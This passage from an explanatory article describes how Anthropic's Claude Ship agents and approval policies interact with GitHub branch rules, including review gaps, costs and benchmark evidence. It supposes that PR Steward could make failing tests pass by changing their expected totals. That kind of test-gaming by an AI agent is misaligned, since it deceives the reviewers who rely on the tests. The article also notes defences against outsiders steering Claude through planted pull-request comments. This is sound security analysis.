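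policy-bot's defaults are stricter about authors. An author's own approval doesn't count unless the team allows it, and neither does approval from someone who has committed to the pull request. This prevents two developers who wrote a change together from being its only reviewers. In another respect the defaults are looser, because existing approvals stay valid after new commits unless the team turns on `invalidate_on_push`.

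None of the conditions that Palantir lists for policy-bot relies on a model's judgment. A team could probably add one by having its own AI reviewer post a status check for policy-bot to read, but it would have to build and maintain that reviewer, and Mawer's concern about misled answers would still apply. policy-bot reports its decision as a check, not an approving review, so it can require human review but can't supply an approval that GitHub's own rules require.

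GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes two separate features. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't count towards merge requirements. If an administrator turns on approvals, which are off by default, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts towards the required number. GitHub dismisses that approval when someone pushes new commits.

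Administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations. An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories, enable them for some, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can then choose which file paths Copilot may approve. This gives a large company more central control than a policy file that anyone with permission to merge can add, although an Owner of the Claude organisation can turn Claude Approvals off everywhere.

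With the settings GitHub describes, a team can let Copilot approve changes in `docs/`, but it can't make the number of human reviewers depend on the size of a change or on the answer to a question the team has written. Copilot's approval is easier to interpret than Claude's in one respect, because Copilot reviews the code first, while Claude can approve a change without reviewing its code.

A team that uses both Copilot and Claude should check how their approvals add up. GitHub can count an approval from each, so the two might be enough on a branch that requires two approvals. An administrator who raised the requirement from one approval to two so that a person would always review the change could end up with two AI approvals instead.

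## How review, fixing and approval connect on GitHub

Claude Ship's agents each have their own trigger, so they don't always review, fix and approve in the order Anthropic presents. Claude Approvals can even approve a change before anything has reviewed it. GitHub's branch rules apply last and determine whether the change can merge.

| | What starts it | What it adds to the pull request | What it doesn't do |
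|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review | Opening, a push or a comment, depending on the repository's settings | Comments on lines of code, a summary and a neutral check | Approve or block |
| PR Steward | A newly opened pull request, or a comment in Manual mode | Commits, and a comment after each push | Approve or merge |
| Claude Approvals | A pull request into the default branch, once that branch has a policy | A check, a comment with reasons and sometimes an approving review | Merge, or read test results |
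| GitHub branch rules | An attempt to merge | A list of what is still missing | Judge whether anyone read the code |

### Code Review

For each repository, an Owner of the Claude organisation chooses when reviews start. With "Once after PR creation", a review starts when a developer opens a pull request or marks a draft as ready. "After every push" adds a review each time someone pushes commits, and closes the comment threads about problems those commits fixed. With "Manual", no review starts until someone comments `@claude review`.

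That comment works under all three settings, and on drafts, which the automatic settings skip. Whoever writes it needs write access to the repository. Outsiders usually submit pull requests from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under another account, and the comment is the only way to start a review of those. This means outsiders can't run up a team's bill by opening pull requests, but a maintainer has to remember to ask for the review.

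During the research preview, a review took 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's documentation. At those prices, reviewing a pull request with four pushes after it opens would cost $75 to $125 under "After every push", because Code Review would run five times. Teams can now choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review level for each repository. A quick review is presumably cheaper, since Anthropic bills by the amount of text the model processes.

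Before Code Review posts a finding, a verification step checks it against the code's behavior. The launch post calls this step adversarial, which suggests it is meant to disprove each finding. Code Review posts the remaining findings as comments on the relevant lines, each with a severity label and a collapsed explanation of why Claude flagged the problem.

An Important finding is a bug worth fixing before the merge. In an example from Anthropic's lesson for developers, an insurance service's error-handling code logged a whole response, including the policyholder's name. The same review labelled a missing test a Nit. It also found that a panel refetched its data every time the page redrew, although a planning document in the repository required it to keep a copy. A colleague looking only at the changed lines would probably have missed that, because the requirement was in a file the pull request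 didn't touch.

Code Review's default scope is narrower than that example. It looks for bugs that would break production and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can change this in `REVIEW.md`, a file of plain-language instructions in the repository's root directory. There, the team can redefine what counts as Important, limit the number of Nits, add a check such as "new API routes must have an integration test", or have Code Review skip certain files. Code Review also reads the project's general instructions in `CLAUDE.md` and reports new violations of them as Nits.

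If a policy lets Claude approve whatever passes Code Review, a developer who narrows the definition of Important in `REVIEW.md` may also widen what Claude can approve, without editing the policy. Skip rules raise a similar problem. Teams often skip lockfiles, which record the exact versions of outside libraries, and a review that found nothing because it skipped the file might still count as a pass. A team with such a policy should require a person to approve changes to `REVIEW.md`, and should test what happens to a pull request that contains only skipped files.

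Code Review can't block a merge by itself, because its check always returns a neutral result. ryanvale notes that GitHub treats a neutral result as passing, so if the check were required, GitHub would wait for the review to finish and then allow the merge, whatever the review had found.

A team that wants serious findings to block a merge can write a small CI job instead. The details of Code Review's check end with a count for each severity, such as `{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 0}`, where `normal` means Important. The job reads that line and fails if the `normal` count is above zero, and an administrator makes the job required. The job should also fail when the line is missing, because a review that crashes or times out still ends as neutral, and Code Review skips the pull request when the organisation has reached its spending limit.

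### When a review runs under a policy

Adding an approval policy can turn off automatic reviews. As ryanvale explains, a pull request usually stops getting them when the policy covers every file it changes, unless a matching rule includes `claude/code_review`. This happens in both observe and enforce mode. A policy with the pattern `**` covers every file, so a team that adds one to get more human review could lose its automatic reviews.

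The likely reason for this design is that the policy takes over deciding which changes need a review. It is still a poor default for a team only trying out the product, because nothing on a pull request draws attention to a review that never started.

A rule with `claude: approves` doesn't start a review either. The two behaviours together produce the following results when one rule covers the whole change:

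| What the rule contains | Automatic Code Review | Can Claude approve an unreviewed change? |
|---|---|---|
| `claude: comments` only | Usually stops | No |
| `claude: comments` and Code Review under `advisory` | Follows the repository's setting | No |
| `claude: approves` only | Usually stops | Yes |
| `claude: approves` and Code Review under `advisory` | Follows the repository's setting | Yes |
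| `claude: approves` only if Code Review passes | Can start on opening and after each push | No |

The fourth row is easy to get wrong because listing Code Review under `advisory` lets reviews continue without making Claude's approval depend on them. If a review takes 20 minutes and the policy requires no other answer from a model, Claude could approve well before the first finding appears. Anthropic's remedy is the condition in the last row, which costs more if it makes reviews run after every push.

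The earlier illustrative policy has this problem because neither its general rule nor its stricter rule for billing includes `claude/code_review`. A team that adopted it would probably lose its automatic reviews everywhere, including on changes to refunds. Adding `advisory: [claude/code_review]` to both rules would bring the reviews back. The general rule would also need the condition before Claude's approval showed that a review had taken place.

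### PR Steward

PR Steward starts automatically when someone opens a pull request, though KIberblick reports that it skips drafts and pull requests from forks or bots. A failed dependency update from a bot therefore waits until someone deals with it. In Manual mode, Steward starts only when a developer comments `@claude steward`. Anthropic recommends on its product page that teams begin in Manual mode and switch to automatic starts once they trust the agent.

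Steward reads the results of failing checks, conflicts with the main branch, and comments from Code Review, other review tools and people, then pushes commits to the pull request's branch. It posts a comment after each push, so a returning developer can start there instead of comparing versions. The developer can direct Steward's work with a comment that begins `@claude`, or stop it with `@claude stop`.

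Steward can keep a pull request moving while its author does something else. Osmani says this is usual on the Claude Code team, where an agent has often dealt with a reviewer's comment before the author returns. But if Code Review runs after every push, each of Steward's fixes starts another review, which may produce more comments for Steward to fix. To keep this cycle from going on too long, Anthropic suggests an instruction in `REVIEW.md` that limits later reviews to Important findings. The cost also matters because, according to KIberblick, Steward has no spending limit until the team creates one.

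Anthropic designed Steward not to approve or merge pull requests, but Steward's fixes can still lead to a merge. If a developer has turned on auto-merge and a failing test is the last obstacle, GitHub merges the change as soon as Steward's fix makes the test pass. Anthropic tells teams to use branch protection to require any approvals they want before a merge.

Steward's commits can also change which policy rules apply to a pull request. The earlier change to rounding in `lib/currency.py` matches only the general rule, so no colleague has to look at it. Suppose the refund tests then fail because the totals are off by a cent. If Steward fixes the calculation in `billing/refunds.py`, the pull request now touches the billing folder, so the stricter rule applies and a colleague has to approve.

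Steward might instead make the tests pass by changing the totals they expect. The billing rule would then not match, and only the author would have to look at the change. Automatic fixing is therefore another reason to apply the billing rule to test files that record amounts of money.

### Claude Approvals and GitHub's branch rules

Claude Approvals evaluates pull requests into the default branch. According to ryanvale, a pull request into any other branch usually gets no Approvals check unless it edits the policy or a classifier, so a team that wants special rules for a release branch should first test them with a trial pull request into that branch.

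Approvals compares the changed files, the facts and any classifier answers with the policy, and its check shows what is still missing. If the check's title is "Withheld", Approvals is holding back a passing result, and the check's summary gives the reason. If a mistake in the policy file makes the policy unusable, the check fails until someone fixes the file.

A developer who can't see why a ten-line change needs two people can find the reasons in Claude's comment. The change may fall under a rule for a folder she barely touched.

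A permissive policy still has limits. Claude doesn't approve changes to files that no rule covers, and KIberblick lists a few kinds of change that it never approves under any policy:

- Edits to `.gitattributes`, a settings file that can make GitHub collapse a file's changes as if a program had generated them
- Symbolic links, which are files that only point to another location
- Submodule references, which fix the version of another repository that the project includes

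In all of these cases, the changed lines may show little of their effect. For example, changing one submodule reference can bring in thousands of lines of outside code. CODEOWNERS is also protected, like the policy file.

GitHub then applies its branch rules to the approving reviews and to the required checks on the latest commit. It doesn't read the policy itself, so an empty seat can block a merge only if an administrator has made the Approvals check required.

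### New commits after an approval

An approval applies to the code as it was when the reviewer approved it, but a pull request often changes afterwards. This happens more often with PR Steward, which may push a fix minutes after a colleague approves.

It is unclear whether Claude withdraws its own approval when a new commit arrives, because Anthropic's outline of how Approvals evaluates a pull request ends with the approving review. Copilot's approval lapses after a new push.

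Approvals seems to evaluate a pull request more than once. A policy that uses Code Review in a condition can start a new review after every push, which would make little sense if the first decision were final. But a new evaluation doesn't necessarily remove an earlier approving review from GitHub's count.

In the rounding example, Claude might approve the pull request when only `lib/currency.py` has changed. Steward then edits the refund code, and the policy no longer allows Claude to approve. If the earlier review stays on the pull request and the branch requires one approval, GitHub could still count that approval. The developer could then merge a change to billing code with an approval that the policy would no longer allow.

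Two GitHub settings reduce this risk. The first is a branch rule that dismisses existing approvals when someone pushes new commits, which should remove Claude's approval along with everyone else's. Colleagues then have to approve again even after small fixes, so some teams will dislike the rule, particularly if Steward pushes often.

The other is to make the Claude Approvals check required. GitHub attaches each check to a particular commit, so a pass on the old commit doesn't carry over to the new one, and the merge has to wait for a fresh result. In the example, that result would show that the change now needs a second person. This only works if the policy is strict enough to flag the new commit. If Steward had changed only the expected totals in the tests, the check could pass again.

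To see how its setup handles commits pushed after approval, a team can let Claude approve a harmless pull request, push another commit and check the list of reviewers. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating occasionally while the product is in beta.

### The /ship and /steward commands

A developer can get much of the reviewing and fixing done in her own Claude Code session. Osmani's guide is for developers and team leads without administrator rights. It starts with the `/code-review` command, which looks for bugs in a branch before anyone else sees it.

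The `/ship` command does more. On a branch with no pull request yet, it works as follows:

1. It commits all pending changes, creating a branch if necessary. The developer sees a notice first and can press Esc to stop it.
2. It pushes the branch and opens a pull request under the developer's name.
3. It runs `/code-review`, unless Code Review has already reviewed the commit, and fixes the problems it considers valid.
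4. It watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failing checks, conflicts and comments. It stops earlier if someone merges or closes the pull request.

The first step surprises some people because "all pending changes" includes stray files that Git isn't set to ignore. Osmani advises running `git status` beforehand to see what would be included. The second step matters for the approval policy because the developer counts as the author and can fill an approval seat.

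`/ship` won't commit changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or other secrets. It also won't commit files that set rules, including `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` and anything in the `.claude/` or `.github/` folders. The approval policy and the team's classifiers are in `.claude/`, so an agent can't add a looser rule to a pull request at this step. The developer can still commit such a file herself beforehand, though she has to do it deliberately, so the main safeguard is the person who approves the policy change. In a public repository, `/ship` commits nothing, so the developer has to commit her changes first.

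During the watch, `/ship` reads comments from the developer, people with write access and the Claude GitHub App. It ignores comments from anyone else, which makes it harder for outsiders to steer Claude by leaving instructions on a public pull request. The developer can add another bot by name, for example with `/ship +my-lint-bot`. Claude treats that bot's comments as claims to check against the code. Typing `/ship stop` ends the watch.

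`/steward` is for a pull request that the developer has already opened, and it runs in the developer's own session. It is easy to confuse with the comment `@claude steward`, which starts the team's PR Steward in Anthropic's cloud.

The team's Code Review may still find problems after a clean result from `/ship`. The local review reads `CLAUDE.md` but not `REVIEW.md`, so it misses any checks written only in `REVIEW.md`. For example, if that file alone requires an integration test for every new API route, a developer may not learn that a test is missing until the pull request is open. Neither command replaces approval, which still depends on the branch rules and the policy.

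### A documentation fix at Anthropic

Pogorelec describes a correction to Anthropic's Analytics API documentation that went through most of this sequence in one evening. Claude Tag opened the pull request in answer to a product manager's question, and Code Review, a documentation reviewer and Claude Approvals each passed it. The account doesn't mention PR Steward, presumably because nothing needed fixing.

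Claude both wrote and approved this change, which GitHub wouldn't allow a person to do from a single account. The documentation reviewer was the only person known to have checked the text after Claude wrote it. If Claude Tag opened the pull request from its own account, no author filled a seat, so a rule with `seats: 1` would have required that reviewer's approval.

The effect of Claude's approval depended on the branch rules. If the repository required one approval, the reviewer had already given it and Claude's made no difference. If it required two, Claude's approval saved someone from having to find a second colleague in the evening. Either way, more effort was probably saved earlier, when the product manager got a finished correction without having to find someone to write it.

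## Turning a policy on, and when a change can merge without a second person

Claude Approvals does nothing in a repository until someone merges a policy file into the default branch. After that, the policy can stop automatic reviews, add to the organisation's bill and, in enforce mode, let Claude approve changes. Whether a second person looks at every change depends on both the policy and GitHub's branch rules, and Anthropic's documentation lists several combinations that let a change merge without that review.

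### Who can turn Approvals on or off

KIberblick reports that an Owner of the Claude organisation must first switch on Claude Ship in the organisation's settings. Once the prerequisites are in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's default branch can turn on Approvals there. No administrator has to agree to the policy itself.

In a repository with no branch rules, one developer could do this alone. Approvals probably doesn't check the pull request that adds the first policy, because the default branch has no policy to apply yet. Only GitHub can require a colleague's review. A team can set this up beforehand by assigning the `.claude/` folder to a few senior engineers in CODEOWNERS and requiring review from code owners. KBY Technologies also recommends code-owner review for the policy file, since it determines which changes skip human review.

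An Owner can turn Approvals off for the whole organisation, and it stays off even if someone merges another policy file. ryanvale advises teams to use this official procedure instead of deleting the file or switching modes, and to check their review settings and merge rules afterwards. For example, if the branch rules still require the Approvals check, pull requests may wait for a result that never arrives.

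### Observe mode and enforce mode

In observe mode, the policy reports what it would decide, but Claude approves nothing. In enforce mode, the policy's decisions take effect. According to ryanvale, a file with no `mode` line is in enforce mode, so a developer who omits the line to be cautious turns enforcement on.

| | Observe mode | Enforce mode |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the check | Starts with "(observe mode)" and shows what the policy would decide | Shows what is still missing |
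| Claude's approving review | Never appears | Can appear where the policy allows it |
| Effect if GitHub requires the check | Normally none | Blocks the merge until the change satisfies the policy |
| Automatic Code Review | Can stop | Can stop |
| Charges | Possible | Possible |

In observe mode, the Approvals check usually ends with a neutral result, which GitHub treats as passing. A pass therefore means only that the check isn't blocking the merge. Suppose a team's trial policy covers every file but leaves out `claude/code_review`, so automatic reviews stop. If a developer opens a pull request, the tests pass and the check comes back neutral, GitHub shows nothing wrong even though neither a person nor Code Review has read the change.

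Observe mode can still hold up a few pull requests. A change to the policy or to a classifier may have to wait for a person, and a broken policy file makes the check fail. If an administrator has already made the check required, a typo in the policy could block every merge until someone fixes it.

### The order Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's product page advises teams to add one agent at a time, starting with one repository. The team first turns on Code Review with a monthly spending limit, and checks the average cost per review before adding repositories. It then adds PR Steward in Manual mode. Last, it turns on the approval policy in observe mode. When the policy's decisions match those of the team's reviewers, the team switches it to enforce mode and makes the check required.

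KIberblick and KBY Technologies suggest comparing the policy with real reviews for a few weeks. ryanvale adds that a team should write down its review settings, required checks and approval requirements before the trial, then try at least one ordinary change and one change to the policy or a classifier. The team should record the expected and actual results for each. Without those notes, it's hard to tell whether a missing review is a fault or an effect of the new file.

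Counting how often reviewers found a real problem in the changes Claude would have approved is more useful than measuring how often Claude matched their decisions. If reviewers approve 90 of every 100 pull requests without asking for changes, a policy that let Claude approve everything would match them 90% of the time and let through all ten that needed work. A short trial proves little even with the better measure, because if reviewers found nothing wrong in 40 changes Claude would have approved, the true share with problems could plausibly be as high as 7%.

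The last two steps are also worth reversing. In a repository that requires one approval but doesn't yet require the Approvals check, switching to enforce mode can only loosen the merge requirements, because Claude's approvals start to count on GitHub while an empty seat still doesn't block a merge. An administrator can avoid this by making the check required during observe mode, when it rarely blocks a merge, and then switching to enforce mode.

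### What Anthropic bills

Claude Ship's agents use credits that the organisation pays for separately from its plan. KIberblick notes that Anthropic gives no fixed price per review. At the research preview's average of $15 to $25 per review, a team with forty pull requests a week would pay roughly $2,600 to $4,300 a month to have each one reviewed once.

Approvals can add charges as soon as the policy file reaches the default branch. Anthropic can bill for classifiers and for any Code Reviews the policy starts in both observe and enforce modes, so switching from enforce back to observe doesn't stop the charges. A policy that uses only paths and numbers of people should cost little or nothing to apply, since it doesn't require a model.

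Someone with permission to merge can therefore also commit the organisation to new spending. An Owner can cap Code Review's monthly cost, but ryanvale warns against treating a limit on PR Steward as a budget for Approvals. According to KIberblick, any agent that is still on keeps running and billing after usage credits are turned off, so an Owner has to switch off Claude Ship itself to stop the charges.

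Anthropic's analytics page estimates what Code Review costs in each repository. The estimates use list prices and cover only reviews that Claude posted, so they may not match the invoice. A team running a trial would benefit from checking both the page and the invoice.

Some Enterprise customers can try this with free credits. Anthropic offers eligible organisations at least $10,000 in credits, which they must claim by 15 January 2027 and use within 30 days of claiming. KIberblick reports a maximum of $50,000, with the amount depending on how many people in the organisation have Claude Code. At the preview price, $10,000 would cover about 400 to 670 reviews. Having a policy ready before claiming the credits would leave the full 30 days for a trial.

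### When GitHub doesn't require the check

Anthropic's documentation lists four common ways a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. In the simplest, no administrator has made the Approvals check required.

Suppose a policy in enforce mode requires two people for billing code, while GitHub requires only passing tests. A developer changes how the company calculates refunds. The check's title shows that the change is waiting for another person, but the merge button still works, and she merges it. She may have ignored the rule unintentionally, because developers get used to checks that never block anything.

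To close this gap, an administrator makes the Claude Approvals check required on the default branch, and the team puts the policy in enforce mode. The administrator should also look at who can bypass the branch rules, since GitHub lets a repository exempt some people. The administrator should test the requirement before extending it to other branches, because pull requests into those branches usually get no Approvals check and could wait indefinitely.

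### When the policy is satisfied without a colleague

A required check doesn't help if the policy requires only the author, as with `seats: 1`, because the check can pass immediately. With `seats: 0`, a bot could switch the company to a new version of its payment library without any person reviewing the change.

Raising the number to `seats: 2` brings in a colleague for a developer's own change. KIberblick gives a more exact setting, which leaves the author out of the count:

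```yaml
seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
```

`count: 1` requires one person, `from` limits who that can be, and the exclamation mark excludes the pull request's authors. The quotation marks are needed because YAML gives a special meaning to an exclamation mark at the start of a value.

Both settings require a colleague to approve a developer's own pull request. If a bot opens the pull request, `seats: 2` requires two people, while the longer setting requires only one, because it always means one person other than the author. A team that gets many automatic dependency updates will probably prefer the longer setting.

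### When GitHub counts Claude's approval

Many teams rely on a branch rule that requires one approval, and some have written it into their procedures. A company might tell its auditors that GitHub won't merge any change until a second person has approved it. That is true while only people approve changes. If the company later adopts a policy that lets Claude approve changes to internal tools, the statement becomes false even though nobody has edited a GitHub setting, because `claude[bot]` can now give the approval that the branch rule requires.

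Anthropic's lesson for developers advises requiring review from code owners, which closes this gap because Claude's approval doesn't replace an owner's. But GitHub doesn't require an owner's approval for files that have no owner, so CODEOWNERS has to cover everything the team cares about. A line for `*`, which matches every file, sets a default owner.

A team can also require two approvals instead of one, so that Claude supplies at most one of them. This is quick to set up, but changes that Claude may not approve then need approval from two colleagues, and Copilot could still supply the second approval on changes that Claude approves.

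### When Claude approves a change that nothing has reviewed

A rule with `claude: approves` does not start a Code Review by itself. KIberblick highlights Anthropic's warning about combining such a rule with auto-merge or a merge queue, which can let changes merge without anybody having read them.

Suppose a team wants updates to its outside libraries to merge quickly. Its policy has `claude: approves` and `seats: 0` for those files, GitHub requires one approval and passing tests, and auto-merge is on. When a bot proposes a new version of a library, Claude approves it, and GitHub merges it once the tests pass. No person has seen the update, and no AI reviewer has checked it for bugs.

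Requiring Code Review to pass first closes this gap, because the update would then have to wait for a review. If the review did not run because the organisation had reached its spending limit, there should be no pass, and a person would have to approve the update.

However, this condition doesn't bring in a person when the review succeeds. To have someone look at each update, the team also has to require a seat, and GitHub has to require the check. With auto-merge on, GitHub waits only for what it requires, so the order matters less than it seems.

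Most of these settings work only in combination. A seat that excludes the author has no effect on merging if GitHub doesn't require the check, and requiring the check adds nothing if the author alone can satisfy the policy. Required code-owner review works without either, and it keeps working if the policy file contains a mistake or the beta product changes, so it's the safer choice for code that should always have a second reader, such as billing. The policy is more useful when the review requirement should depend on the change.

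### Files that always need a person

Approvals requires a person for some files whatever the policy contains. Mawer lists them:

- Approval policy files
- Anything in `.claude/classifiers/`
- The `REVIEW.md` file in the root directory
- `CODEOWNERS`
- `.gitmodules`, which records where the project's submodules come from
- `.gitattributes`
- Symbolic links and submodule references

Most of these files affect what reviewers see or which rules apply. If Claude could approve a change to the policy, a developer might widen Claude's powers with Claude's own approval.

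Policy and classifier edits need a person, but that person can be the author, so a developer who wants to relax the billing rule could satisfy Approvals by herself. A colleague has to look at the edit only if GitHub requires an approval that Claude can't give, or if the team's policy has its own rule for these files that excludes authors.

Mawer's larger concern is what the list leaves out. It doesn't include:

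- `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which give coding agents standing instructions for the project
- `.mcp.json`, which connects Claude Code to outside tools and data
- `.github/`, the folder that holds the project's CI workflows, among other things

Mawer quotes the policy documentation on this point: "Don't rely on other files being protected." A team has to protect these files itself.

A bad edit to one of these files can do more harm than a bug in ordinary code. If a developer adds "skip input validation in internal services" to `CLAUDE.md` to get past a problem in one service, Claude Code may follow that instruction in every later change to the other services. Each of those changes might look reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know about the instruction. Code Review also reads `CLAUDE.md`, so it could start reporting code that does validate its input.

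CI workflows need even more care because teams rely on CI as a separate safeguard. A required check passes when its job succeeds, so GitHub can show it as passing even if someone has edited the workflow file so that the job finishes without running the tests. Approvals ignores an edited policy until someone merges it, but for ordinary pull requests within a repository, GitHub usually runs the edited workflow immediately, so a single pull request could weaken the tests and then be checked by the weakened version.

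According to Osmani, the `/ship` command is more cautious, since it won't commit `CLAUDE.md` or anything in `.github/`. The shorter list in Approvals is defensible, because `/ship` commits files the developer may not have checked, while the protected list overrides a policy the team wrote deliberately. A long list would also get in the way of teams that edit these files daily. But many people will assume the two lists match.

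One additional rule covers the missing files. This illustration uses the setting that excludes authors:

```yaml
  - purpose: "These files control our agents, tools and tests."
    paths: ["**/AGENTS.md", "**/CLAUDE.md", ".mcp.json", ".github/**"]
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The patterns for `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` are meant to match files in subfolders, since a large project can have such a file in each part of its code. The team can use a trial pull request to check whether they also match the copies in the root directory. The team can add the rule anywhere in its policy, because the strictest verdict applies.

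### The permissive starter policy

The setup documentation offers starter policies that a team can copy. The first contains a line that Mawer calls the most dangerous in the product. Under that line, Claude may approve a pull request once Code Review passes, and "one is enough", with the author counting as that one person.

When Mawer tested this policy against a real repository, almost every change that edited an agent's instructions, a dependency or a CI workflow could have merged without anyone but its author looking at it.

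This finding shows what the policy permits. It doesn't show how many of those changes were harmful, or how many would have merged without a second person if the team had kept other safeguards. It also comes from one repository. Still, the result should hold fairly widely because it follows from how the policy is written. After a pass, the policy lowers the requirement for every kind of file, and most of the files Mawer examined aren't on the protected list. Another repository would have a different number of such changes, but the same kinds would get through.

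A branch rule that requires one approval wouldn't prevent this. Suppose a developer edits the workflow that publishes the company's app, and Code Review finds nothing wrong. She counts as the required person, Claude's review supplies the approval that GitHub requires, and the check passes. She can then merge the change alone, even though the team may have turned on every feature that appears relevant, including a required check and a required approval. Required code-owner review would stop the merge, as long as the workflow had an owner.

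The two-person example on Anthropic's main documentation page for Approvals is much stricter. Once the team enforces that policy and requires the check, a colleague has to approve the workflow edit, but also every corrected typo.

Anthropic's launch post recommends that most customers start in observe mode before requiring the check. Even the permissive policy is fairly safe to try this way, because Claude's approvals don't appear and existing branch rules still apply. A team could leave it in observe mode for a few weeks and list the changes that only their authors would have seen. For a team unsure which files matter, that list may be more useful than a discussion of folder names. The danger is that the team then switches to enforce mode because the trial went smoothly, even though the trial included no approvals from Claude that could have caused problems.

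The strict example is a better base for the policy a team finally enforces. The team can lower the requirement for a few harmless kinds of change, such as edits to a folder of internal notes, and keep it for everything else. If the team overlooks a file, changes to it take some extra reviewing time, whereas under the permissive policy they could merge unread.

Dependency updates are the hardest changes to assign to Claude or a person. KIberblick suggests that Claude's approval may be fine for them, as for documentation and typos, but Mawer and KBY Technologies would keep a person involved. An update can bring in thousands of lines of outside code while changing only one version number in the repository, so neither a hurried colleague nor an AI reviewer learns much from the visible change. A person's review helps only if they check what the new version contains and whether the project needs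 it. A team might let Claude approve small updates to development tools and require a person for any library that runs in the finished product. Approvals can apply that distinction only if the files or a classifier's answer show which kind of library is being updated, and many projects list both kinds in the same file.

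## Whether Claude's approval can replace a person's

A good policy controls where Claude may approve changes, but a team still has to decide whether to let Claude approve anything at all. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Human review is the bottleneck, and much of it is cursory.
2. Automated review finds defects well enough on routine changes.
3. A written policy can tell routine changes from risky ones.

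If all three premises are true, a team that lets Claude approve routine changes gives up little and frees its reviewers for the changes that need them. The evidence that reviewers are struggling to keep up is good. The evidence on bug-finding is mixed, though the tools are improving quickly. The weakest premise is that a policy can recognise a routine change.

### How carefully people review

When Anthropic introduced Code Review in March, it reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. The share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% before it adopted the tool to 54% afterwards.

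Many changes need no comments, so colleagues didn't necessarily neglect the pull requests outside the 16%. Most of the increase presumably comes from Code Review's own comments, so it doesn't show that people now read more closely. But Code Review finds issues in 31% of Anthropic's pull requests under 50 lines and in 84% of those over 1,000 lines, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. If most of those findings are real, people had probably been approving many changes with problems they hadn't noticed.

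Other companies are under similar pressure. At the software company Honeycomb, merges to the main repository on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Its codebase doubled in sixteen and a half months, while the previous doubling took nearly three years. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, which is no longer true when an agent writes the code.

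Anthropic has also measured how people respond to Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask a developer before the agent runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them, and a later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate proves little by itself.

The later article describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

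All of this evidence is about prompts, and people probably review pull requests better than they answer prompts. A prompt interrupts someone doing other work, while a reviewer opens a pull request to judge it. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and a pull request is arguably closer to a plan than to a single command. The decline after 50 prompts is still a warning for any team that sends its reviewers dozens of small changes a day.

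Cursory human review is a weak safeguard, but that justifies replacing it only if the replacement finds at least as much.

### How many bugs automated reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave an AI agent the repository as it stood at that point. The agent reviewed the change without being told that it contained a bug. Three models judged whether the bug appeared among the agent's top five comments. The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories.

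Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, used a similar method on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. The two benchmarks produced very different results:

| Reviewer | Test | Known bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | CRBugBench, all public tasks | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CRBugBench, bugs that people caught before the merge | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CRBugBench, bugs that people found after the merge | 64.2% |
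| Claude Opus 4.6 | CRBugBench, all public tasks | 47.7% |
| Best agents tested | CR-Bench-v2 | About 33% |
| Gemini Code Assist | CR-Bench-v2 | 8.1% |

Claude missed about a fifth of the bugs found before the merge, all of which human reviewers had caught. It found nearly two-thirds of the bugs discovered after the merge, all of which had escaped the original review. People and Claude often miss different bugs, which is a strong reason to add an automated reviewer but a much weaker reason to remove the human one.

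Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 tasks from one large company's private repositories, where performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs require knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. Most Claude Ship customers presumably work on private code, so the public results probably overstate how well the tool would work for them.

The low scores in CR-Bench-v2 are a poor guide to Code Review because Pereira and colleagues tested older and smaller models, none of them Claude, and some of their agents made only a single pass over the changed lines. But they also found that Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, caught 8.1% of the known bugs even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges Code Review by how helpful its comments seem could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it catches. Pereira and colleagues conclude that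 agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what merges.

Their conclusion may soon be out of date. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 in the table reflects five months of progress, and Anthropic has since released a newer Opus model. InfoQ (2026) reports a similar difference on a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning. When Anthropic later ran Code Review on the pull request that had caused the bug, Opus 4.7 found it when given enough of the repository to read, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This was only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about.

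There is less evidence on false alarms. CRBugBench doesn't measure them, and Anthropic's figure of under 1% counts only the findings that engineers marked as wrong. Yang and colleagues summarise two less favourable earlier studies, both of which used much older models. In one, an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average. In the other, a controlled experiment, AI reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers reported but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save the developers time.

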